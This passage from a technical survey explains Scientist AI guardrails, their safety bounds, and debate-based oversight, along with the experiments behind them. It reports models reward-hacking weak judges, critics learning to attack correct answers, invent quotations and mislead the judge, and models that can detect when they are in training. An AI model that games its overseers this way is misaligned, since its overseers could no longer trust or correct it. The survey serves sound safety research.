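Here $Q(y \mid x)$ is the Predictor's probability for statement $y$ in context $x$, $\tilde Q$ is the published value, and "do" means that something outside the Predictor sets that value. If several values satisfy the equation, the Scaffold picks one by explicit rules, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm, so it would publish 5% for the bank. The system's answer still affects the bank, but the preference behind it is in code that people can read and audit. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these "what if you said $q$" questions is still an open problem.

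### A cautious check

Suppose an AI agent wants to take an action, and two theories about the situation fit the evidence. One has a posterior of 0.9 and puts the risk of harm at 0.01. The other has a posterior of 0.1 and puts the risk at 0.6. The averaged risk is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.009 + 0.06 = 0.069$$

Most of the averaged risk comes from the less likely theory. If the limit is 0.05, the guardrail blocks the action. A guardrail that used only the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.01 and allow it.

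Averaging doesn't always make a check cautious enough. A limit of 0.07 would let the action through, but if the second theory is true, the real risk is almost nine times the average. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) addresses this with a bound on the posterior of the true theory, which, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, never falls below $\delta$ times its starting probability. If both theories started at 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the minimum is 0.05. The second theory is still above it at 0.1, so a stricter check, which uses the highest risk given by any theory above the minimum, would put the risk at 0.6. Such a check would also block many harmless actions. Like the guarantees for Bayesian mixtures such as AIXI's, the bound assumes that the true theory is among the hypotheses.

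The example also shows that the check depends on the Explainer, even though the Explainer is untrusted. If it never proposes the second theory, the check returns 0.01 and the action goes ahead, however honest the Predictor is. Even an honest Explainer that samples theories in proportion to their probability would miss this one 59% of the time with five samples and 4% of the time with thirty.

In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues do not set a limit on the probability of harm itself. They compare the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, measured in log-odds:

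$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1 - p_{\text{release}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{withhold}}}{1 - p_{\text{withhold}}} \ \ge\ \alpha \quad \Rightarrow \quad \text{withhold}$$

Here each $p$ is the Predictor's probability of the harmful event and $\alpha$ is the limit. If the risk were 1% without the answer and 6.9% with it, the difference would be about 2.0. It would be about the same if the answer raised the risk from 50% to 88%, or from one in a million to about seven in a million. Designers therefore have to choose $\alpha$ with the background risk in mind. The rule also assumes that silence is safe, which is false if, for example, a patient needs a warning.

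### The safety argument, step by step

The paper's main result is an upper bound on the chance that training produces a *dangerous Predictor*. The designers specify a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to an outside server to escape human control. A Predictor is dangerous if, over its whole deployment with the Guardrail in place, it raises the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. This increase is measured using the *ideal posterior*, the probabilities that perfect reasoning would derive from the training data and the prior.

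Training minimizes a loss that is zero only when the Predictor matches the ideal posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the ideal posterior, behind its own Guardrail, would be safe over a whole deployment. The limit on each answer doesn't guarantee this. With $\alpha = 0.6$, 20 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.5 would all pass, and if the increases add up, they multiply the odds of harm by about 22,000. If both assumptions hold and training brings the Predictor close enough to the ideal posterior, the finished system is safe.

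**Dangerous Predictors should be rare among equally accurate ones.** Real training never reaches the target, so the argument also has to cover imperfect Predictors. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands by loss and define $R_{\text{shell}}$ as the largest share of randomly initialized networks in any band that would be dangerous. They expect it to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

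Training might make dangerous Predictors more common within a band than they were at the start. The factor $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits this increase, which is expected to be small because of consequence invariance: the effects of answers don't influence training, so training doesn't directly favour harmful ones.

**The two factors multiply.** Adding up over all the bands gives

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

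If one in a trillion Predictors in the worst band is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most a million times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could make them a trillion times more common, the bound would be 1 and would provide no guarantee.

The final step is simple algebra, so the argument depends on the two factors being small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either in practice. The independence example is also much too optimistic for a neural network, which tends to get similar questions wrong together. If a single misconception, such as that gradual flattery is harmless, caused all 10,000 mistakes, the whole pattern could be almost as likely as that one misconception. The theorem does not assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues call their 1% illustrative. They also note that dangerous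 Predictors would be less rare if harmful errors matched the ways networks of similar loss most easily differ.

They propose searching for dangerous Predictors among many random starting networks and training runs. Finding many would refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Random networks would be especially uninformative because almost all are inaccurate, and the argument requires dangerous Predictors to be rare among accurate ones too.

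A Predictor might also have learned something that its answers don't reveal. The Explainer partly addresses this because it has to state its reasoning in words, and the probabilities of its statements have to be consistent with one another. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this check could miss something the network has learned but cannot put into words.

The theorem, like the guarantees for debate, assumes idealised training and leaves out much of what could go wrong in practice. If the data contain no sign of a new hazard, the ideal posterior will miss it, and the theorem will not cover the resulting harm. It also excludes deliberate misuse, uncoordinated honest mistakes, and questions designed to fool the system.

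### What exists so far

Nobody has published a working Scientist AI, and the July 2026 paper reports no experiments. The closest prototypes are generative flow networks, which learn to sample explanations in proportion to their probability. If three explanations have scores of 6, 3 and 1, a trained network should produce them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The network builds each explanation piece by piece, and training adjusts its choice at each step until the finished explanations appear in these proportions.

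The advantage is that the network doesn't need to list every possibility. With five variables, there are 29,281 possible loop-free diagrams of which variable influences which, and with ten there are about 4 × 10¹⁸. In 2022 Tristan Deleu, Bengio and others used generative flow networks to infer such diagrams from data. Bengio and colleagues cite this work as an early implementation of training towards a posterior. In 2024 Edward Hu, Bengio and others applied related methods to language models. These systems are evidence for the sampling idea behind the Explainer, but they do not test contextualized data, consequence invariance on questions about the wider world, or the Guardrail.

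| Part | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Contextualization | Requirements published, but no algorithm |
| Predictor | In development, with no published results |
| Explainer | Related sampling methods exist, but not the full component |
| Guardrail | Defined mathematically, and planned as the first use |
| Agents built on the Predictor | A current research direction, outside the safety theorem |

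The one experimental paper on LawZero's publication list is about existing language models. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while they processed a chosen sentence, then asked the models which sentence was affected. The models easily identified it, often with perfect accuracy. Some also learned from examples to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers commonly use during training. A model might therefore be able to detect when it is in training, which would matter for any test for hidden goals. The results are not evidence for or against Scientist AI.

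LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million, which gives it more resources to build the missing parts. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In November 2026 Bengio told CBS News that faster progress in AI had led LawZero to adopt shorter-term goals. It now wants to show that AI can be trained in a way that does not almost systematically lead it to cheat and hide the cheating.

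The short-term products may differ from the July design, in which the Predictor starts from random weights and not from a pretrained language model. The Logic's *the small team in montreal trying to save the world from ai* reports that the immediate goal is a tool attached to existing models, and that a completely new model could come later. The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare applies to networks that start from random weights, so it would not cover a product that started from a pretrained model, which may already have learned to imitate people with goals. Bengio and colleagues do suggest fine-tuning a pretrained model as an experiment, to see whether their training objective makes it safer or better at reasoning.

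### Objections and replies

A system that only answers questions can still affect the world through its answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes informal experiments in which one person played a confined AI and tried to talk another into releasing it, with a surprisingly high success rate. One remedy in the paper is to let the AI choose only from a short list of answers believed to be safe. LawZero wants a more useful system, so it relies on removing any motive the system might have to persuade.

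Bengio and colleagues use a toy world to show that an accurate forecaster can still steer what it predicts. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and any published probability of "up" between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability. A forecaster could publish 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. This would push the number towards 10, although every forecast was accurate. A consequence-invariant forecaster cannot do this, because if it pushes the number upwards at 5, it has to push equally hard downwards at −5.

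However, the rule allows a forecaster to push the number towards zero from both sides, because mirroring that behaviour leaves it unchanged. The protection depends on finding such symmetries in the world, and real events rarely have an exact mirror image. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat and leave it for later work. They require only the training process to be symmetric, since an imperfect Predictor will almost certainly break the symmetry somewhere.

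Another objection is that the ideal posterior takes too much computation to calculate. Bengio and colleagues reply that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computation, and that a system can allow for its errors in the meantime. For instance, if the Predictor's estimates might be off by up to 0.03, a guardrail with a limit of 0.05 should block anything it rates above 0.02. This works if the size of the error is known, but nobody can measure it directly without computing the ideal posterior.

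The errors also matter more in a guardrail than in ordinary forecasting. Even if the accuracy claims hold, a Predictor can be badly overconfident on rare questions, and a capable agent that tries many plans may find exactly the ones the guardrail wrongly approves. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said at LawZero's launch that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If so, LawZero has to make its system both honest and as capable as the leading companies' models.

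Learning cause and effect may be difficult for a system that cannot act. Sutton's agent would learn it by trying things, and scientists do experiments for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor can learn from records of other people's experiments, and that the Scaffold or human researchers can run searches and new tests. The Predictor's data would then include interventions as well as passive observations. But someone has to decide which experiments are worth running, and a system that chooses them well already does part of what an agent does.

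People could also turn the Predictor into an agent. A short program could list 100 possible actions, ask the Predictor how likely each is to achieve some goal, carry out the most likely one and repeat. The program would supply the goal, so the Predictor would not need one of its own. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that Scientist AI could be misused and would need restricted access. They think a public version could be safe if it allowed only factual questions, refused questions about what an agent would do, and used another copy of the system to filter out harmful requests. Anyone who obtained the weights could bypass these restrictions.

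LawZero intends to build agents on the Predictor, with their goals written in code that people can inspect. The safety theorem does not cover these agents, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes as a current research direction.

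## Debate: training strong systems under weaker judges

Debate is meant for supervisors who are weaker than the systems they supervise, whereas Bengio's guardrail would have to match the agent it monitors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue before a human judge and learn from the judge's verdicts. The judge may be unable to find the right answer alone, but only has to recognise which system won the argument.

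### The game and its central claim

A debate has four steps.

1. Both systems receive a question, and each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training adjusts both systems to win more often.

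Once training is over, users need only the answer from the first step.

Suppose a judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that express passport service takes two weeks, and he wins if Alice has no answer to that. The judge hears only one line of argument out of a vast number of possible ones, but it is informative because each side has picked its strongest reply at every turn.

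Debate depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. If lying is harder, they hope that both systems will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

Complexity theory gives a reason for optimism about debate. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations could in theory use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. For example, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion and splits that total into counts for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that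 count in the same way. After about 30 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

Debate does not specify how the debaters work internally, unlike LeCun's six modules or Sutton's options, but it is relevant here because any design that succeeds will produce work that people cannot check directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a software change too large for a person to review. One debater writes the change and the other looks for faults in it. Their dispute might narrow to which version of a library the live system uses, which a person can look up.

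### Imitating a capability gap

In 2018 no AI system could out-argue people on difficult questions, so Irving and colleagues instead gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. The debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit, each committed to an answer, and they took turns revealing one pixel to the judge, a small neural network. A tree search picked the debaters' moves, so they needed no training. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

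Hiding information from the judge is a convenient way to imitate a gap in ability, but showing the judge the whole image would close this gap. A person judging a brilliant mathematician may have the complete proof and still be unable to follow it. The debaters also could not lie about a pixel, so the judge always had some reliable facts. A superhuman system's argument may give the judge fewer.

Pairing a weaker model with a stronger one creates a gap in reasoning as well as in knowledge. Researchers can also look for trends across many pairs, as *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) does. But the stronger model may be well below human ability at the task, and a model judge may not make the mistakes that people make. The two models have usually learned from similar data, so they may share blind spots that people and a superhuman AI would not. This last objection is weaker if developers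 use each generation of models to judge the next, because the experiment then resembles the real situation.

### The 2024 experiments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) studied debates about a text that the judge could not see. The debaters read a science-fiction story, and each defended one of two answers to a question about it. They could quote the story, and software marked the genuine quotations. After three rounds, the judge chose an answer. In the baseline, called *consultancy*, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions.

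| What the judge had | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A single consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

A model that could read the story chose correctly about 92% of the time, so debate closed most of the gap for model judges. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is what the central claim predicts, because a skilled liar in a debate faces an equally skilled opponent.

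Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether this also holds when nothing is hidden from the judge. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with several models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Compared with the tougher baseline of a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the judge could not see a text. Elsewhere it helped little or not at all, and the weakest judge did better without it. Much of the gain in the experiments with hidden stories may therefore have come from giving the judge quotations from the story.

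Kenton, Siegel and colleagues got their most encouraging result for debate when they let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, as it would in real use. A judge that heard only a consultant was about as likely to be convinced by a wrong choice as by a right one. With an opponent present, the judge noticed wrong choices much more often, although it also doubted correct ones slightly more. The experiments used models that are now long out of date and did not train any of them to debate. The researchers stress that debate is a proposal for training, so they regarded their results as only weakly promising.

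### When does a debate help the judge?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates when debate works. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of the model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, with no information withheld. In the baseline, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

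They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 70% of the time but gets a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debaters solve alone | Judge solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
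| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Both conditions failed in the two pairs that gained nothing. The size of the gap in problem-solving ability does not explain the results, because on code the pair with the widest gap gained nothing. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but developers could test both conditions with little effort before relying on a debate. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough when nobody is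 training the debaters.

Human judges bring their own opinions. The judges in an early study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), began with no strong view. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a related claim. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one debate.

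The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while a single consultant produced no improvement. These percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. If that was the sample size, the debate moved people towards the truth, but their final accuracy was not clearly better than guessing between two answers. Groups that combined their members' views by weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

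In the same study, debate had mixed effects on model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so debate could help them only a little and could also mislead them.

People may also defer to a model they know is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions and a chatbot to consult. The chatbot alone was right 75% of the time. People using it were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they also read a short argument for each answer. Even with these brief debates, people did no better than if they had accepted every chatbot answer. In a larger experiment without debates, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident even in wrong answers.

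### Training on the verdicts

The 2018 proposal is about systems that learn from many verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics problems. The debaters were a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was a smaller frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results.

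In the baseline, a model called Alice wrote solutions and was rewarded for the judge's approval. It soon learned *reward hacking*, raising its reward by exploiting the judge's errors. Most of its solutions came to include text that imitated the judge's comments, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, a critic called Bob attacked each solution before the judge voted. Alice and Bob were the same model in two roles, and training improved both. The judge voted eight times, so if it accepted the solution six times, Alice received 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

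Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her directly from the answer key. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the weak judge. Her accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which is the more useful result because in real use developers would have no answer key for deciding when to stop.

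Bob's behaviour was less reassuring. Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he almost always attacked, sometimes by quibbling about the wording of the problem. He was rewarded only when the judge rejected Alice's solution, which explains the change. In the game of Irving and colleagues, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to attack a correct one, but this prototype dropped that option.

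Without a word limit, Bob soon won almost every debate with long critiques that exploited the judge's preference for more text. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think training on debates will normally lead to this kind of judge-hacking unless designers restrict the players. Their limits of 50 to 150 words prevented it but also stopped Bob from explaining subtle errors. When they weakened the judge further, Bob invented quotations from Alice's work, but giving Alice a chance to reply restored much of the lost accuracy. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge.

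Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that training might go in circles. Two honest systems might forget how to expose lies because they never met any, and then one of them could start lying and win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues looked for such cycles by matching versions of Alice and Bob from nearby stages of training, and saw no clear ones. Both players seemed to stop improving less than halfway through training. But training settled on a solver who was mostly right and a critic who was often unfair, which is not the equilibrium Irving and colleagues had hoped for.

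### Prover-estimator debate

A debate can also fail when both players are skilled and the judge is perfect. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test tells both players that a factor exists, but no known method finds it in a reasonable time. Bob must name the range where Alice is wrong, but he can only guess. If she divides the range he picks into ten more, and they continue for five rounds, his chance of picking correctly every time is one in 100,000. Beth Barnes reported this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020 after it arose in human debates.

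Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid it by letting Bob express doubt without locating the error. Alice becomes the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. These can be linked, so he can hold that exactly one of ten is false without knowing which.
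4. The protocol draws true-or-false answers at random from Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the original claim would follow. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the process repeats with that as the new claim. Later rounds carry larger rewards, and in the last round human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

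Suppose Bob rates a claim at 90%, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. If Alice called his estimate too high, she gains on average 0.3 times the round's weight. In the large-number example, Bob gives each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice does not know which range contains it either, so she cannot tell whether his 10% is too high or too low for the range she picks, and she gains nothing on average.

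The same weapon can defeat honest arguments, because Bob could cast a little doubt on every subclaim. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires *stability*. Suppose that each subclaim's answer has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, however those errors are combined,

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. If 10 of the 40 turn out to be flawed, the majority disappears. If those 10 are picked at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being overturned, but the conclusion changes every time, so $\rho = 4$. A claim that depends on all 60 of its subclaims being true has $\rho = 60$, because a single error overturns it.

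The theorem has two parts, for an argument with $d$ levels of subclaims. An honest prover who can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever the estimator does. A good estimator can hold any prover to at most

$$\frac{P(\text{prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is an error that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. A prover who is right more often can therefore earn more. The limit on dishonest provers does not need stability. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol may reject it, but a false claim gains nothing from instability.

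The equilibrium is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then responds as well as possible. Like the guarantee for Scientist AI, this guarantee assumes that training gets close to an ideal, which real training may not do.

The computation can also be enormous. Suppose there are ten subclaims at each of five levels, $\rho = 4$, and the prover must be right at least 95% of the time. The honest reward is then 1/4,096, so $\eta$ must be about 0.0000024. The bound on the estimator's work contains the factor $2^{3q}/\eta^2$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per level. That factor is about $2 \times 10^{20}$ here, while the complete argument has only 100,000 smallest parts. A real estimator might need far less work than this bound, but the proven savings apply only to much larger and very stable arguments.

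*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol to other safety researchers. Barnes replied that the stability condition was very strong and seemed to exclude any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected an error in the original definition of stability that had affected the main theorem. The new definition allows such arguments, but the reward for honesty becomes tiny. With ten essential subclaims at each of five levels, it is one in a million. Irving also explained in the discussion that the two players need similar abilities, because a much stronger prover could hide flaws that the estimator cannot suspect.

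### An attempt to train it

Brown-Cohen and Irving called for a working training set-up based on the protocol. Guan and Hou built one in *When Debate Fails* (2026), using small language models with one to eight billion parameters. The models debated answers to questions about long texts. A stronger commercial model stood in for the human judge and ruled on the last subclaim.

The players did not learn the honest strategies that the theory predicts. The estimator's probabilities stayed unreliable, and the prover barely changed during training. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. These weaknesses reinforced each other, because incoherent subclaims made the final rulings noisy, which gave both players little to learn from.

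Guan and Hou rightly do not consider this a refutation of the framework. The theorem assumes that the estimator responds almost perfectly to a prover with coherent, stable arguments, and their experiment met none of these conditions. They also changed the game by training the estimator directly to match the stronger model's rulings, whereas in the theorem the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. An experiment that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions cannot contradict it. The faulty definition of stability did count against the theorem, because it was a mistake in the proof.

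The study is evidence against the hope that ordinary reinforcement learning will reach the equilibrium by itself. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the game or the size of the models caused the failures. Guan and Hou attribute them to the game's structure rather than to scale, but their evidence cannot separate the two. All their models were small, the largest was trained for only 120 rounds over four days, and the debates were too shallow to include the hidden flaws that the protocol was designed to handle. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues got useful learning from a much stronger model, but in a simpler game with one critique and no probabilities.

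Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, and only then letting the two players adapt to each other. If that worked, they would test deep arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. If a dishonest prover kept winning on these arguments against a reliable estimator of similar ability, that would be much stronger evidence that the guarantee does not hold after training.

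## How prototypes are tested and what the tests can show

Guan and Hou could have learned more about why their debate training failed by running the same game with a much larger model. What an experiment can show depends mostly on such comparisons, and researchers made far more of them in some of the seven cases than in others.

| Design and prototype | Test | Baseline | Ablation | Held-out test | Best possible score |
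|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI: agent of Veness and colleagues | Eight small problems and Pacman | Two earlier learners, on the small problems | One-step rollouts in place of tree search | None, and people chose settings for each problem | Known for the small problems, unknown for Pacman |
| Gödel machine: Darwin Gödel Machine | Two programming benchmarks | The first agent and human-designed agents | No archive, or no self-improvement | Full Polyglot, other language models, the other benchmark | 100%, but nobody knows how much a frozen model can reach |
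| LeCun's agent: V-JEPA 2-AC | 20 trials per task on real robot arms | Octo and Cosmos | In later work, no intermediate photographs | Laboratories absent from the training data | 100% |
| OaK: two-room world | How fast the agent plans well | Planning with single moves | Shortest-path option in place of the new one | None | Known, about 0.84 points |
| OaK: AgentOWL | Goals mastered in three Atari games | Learners without options | No world model, or no suggested stepping stones | A new starting point in one game | Every listed goal |
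| Hyperon: OmegaClaw | A conversation | None | None | None | Undefined |
| Scientist AI | None of the whole design | None | None | None | Computable only in very small cases |
| Debate | Accuracy of judges and of a trained solver | Judge alone, or a single consultant | No critic | Answer key kept out of training | 100% |

Researchers can calculate the best achievable score for the AIXI agent and the two-room world, but not for the rest. On Tiger, the AIXI agent matched the optimal average, so no agent could have done noticeably better. SWE-bench's maximum of 100% is less informative. The version that Zhang and colleagues used contains only tasks that people have confirmed to be solvable, but nobody knows how many of them the language model of the time could have solved with ideal software around it, so an agent that scored 50% might have had plenty of room to improve or almost none.

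Held-out tests are also harder to arrange when the prototype includes a pretrained model, whose training data may have included the tasks. Zhang and colleagues thought this likely for SWE-bench and less likely for Polyglot, which fewer people use.

### What a small experiment can establish

A single success is enough to show that something is possible. Veness and colleagues showed that a computable relative of AIXI can learn to play Tiger optimally. V-JEPA 2-AC showed that a robot can plan with a model trained mostly on video, and the Darwin Gödel Machine showed that an agent can raise its own benchmark score by editing its code. Tuning does little to weaken such a conclusion, because it claims only that some version works. But the conclusion covers only what worked. Goertzel's conversation with Max Botnick shows that a language model connected to AtomSpace can find a weak point in a theorem,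 but not whether AtomSpace helped. Generative flow networks show that a network can learn to sample explanations, which is one component of the Scientist AI design.

A single failure can disprove a general claim. In the two-room world, the shortest-path option slowed planning down, so not every sensible-looking shortcut helps a planner. The agent that removed the markers raised its hallucination score, so a higher score did not always mean fewer hallucinations. The critic learned to attack correct solutions, so debate training does not always produce two honest debaters. These experiments, unlike Guan and Hou's, met the conditions of the claims they refuted.

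To show that a component causes a gain, researchers need an ablation or something close to one. Extended Tiger provided this evidence for tree search, and other experiments provided it for the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, AgentOWL's world model and H-JEPA's levels. Ablations can mislead when components overlap. Suppose a programming agent can catch its errors by running the project's tests or by asking a second model for a review, and either method catches nearly all of them. Removing either one alone barely affects performance, but removing both makes the agent much worse. Someone who read the two ablations separately might discard both parts. Goertzel worries about the opposite case, in which mechanisms work only together and removing any one of them would look disastrous.

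Identifying a trend takes several measurements, and the trend may not continue outside the range they cover. H-JEPA's success rate in the maze rose with each added level up to three, then fell with a fourth. If the researchers had stopped at three, adding levels would have seemed to improve the success rate reliably.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 language models choose experiments in AI research. One measure divides the computing an expert needs to reach a given score by the computing the model needs. For the leading models, this ratio has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. The ratio of their final scores to the experts' doubled only about every 14.6 months over the whole period from 2023, with no acceleration.

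Both trends fit the data well. They can differ this much because scores usually flatten late in a run, so a researcher who does slightly better overall may pass the expert's final score many hours earlier. Using the 3-month figure in a forecast therefore requires a reason to measure computing saved rather than quality reached.

### Separating the architecture from the pretrained model

When a prototype contains a pretrained model, the first baseline is the same model without the architecture. A fair test also compares the prototype with a simple alternative that uses the same model and as much computing.

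Builders often skip the equal-computing comparison. The best agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine make several attempts at a task and ask a language model to choose among them. Suppose the first agent solves any given task 20% of the time, its attempts are independent, and someone can always recognize a correct one. Three attempts would then succeed

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$$

of the time, almost the 50.0% that the best evolved agent reached. Real attempts are not independent, since a hard task tends to defeat all three, and a language model sometimes picks the wrong answer. Repetition alone would therefore achieve less than 49%, but only an experiment can show how much less. The main comparisons that Zhang and colleagues made do not include a first agent with extra attempts. Their ablations show that the archive and the self-improvement helped the search, which is a different question.

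Jaffe and Sherburn did check their own software this way. In TasteVal, the model under test acts as the *Researcher*, which designs and interprets experiments but never writes code. A second agent, the *Coder*, is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. This division might make a model perform worse, because the Researcher sees the experiments only through the Coder's reports. To test this, they gave Opus 4.8 both jobs, with the same 40 hours on one graphics processor. Its multiplier was 0.80 when it worked alone and 0.84 when the jobs were divided between two agents. The uncertainty is wide enough that either arrangement could be considerably better, but the single agent cost about half as much to run ($101 against $190).

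A small symbolic system offers the kind of comparison that OmegaClaw lacks. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which has no neural network and solves visual puzzles by searching for short programs that explain the examples. On the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, AlexNot alone solved 13.33% with 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

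*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2025 winner scored 24.03%, so the symbolic part may have added about 7 points. However, the two scores come from different years and perhaps different puzzles. A cleaner test would rerun the neural system alone on the same puzzles. AlexNot uses so little computing that the equal-budget condition would be easy to meet. The 2026 winner solved 91.25%, so both scores are already out of date.

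### The best of many

Searching through many versions of a system creates an error that grows with the number of versions. An agent that would solve half of all tasks in the long run will not solve exactly half of any 60. Its score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}} \approx 0.065$$

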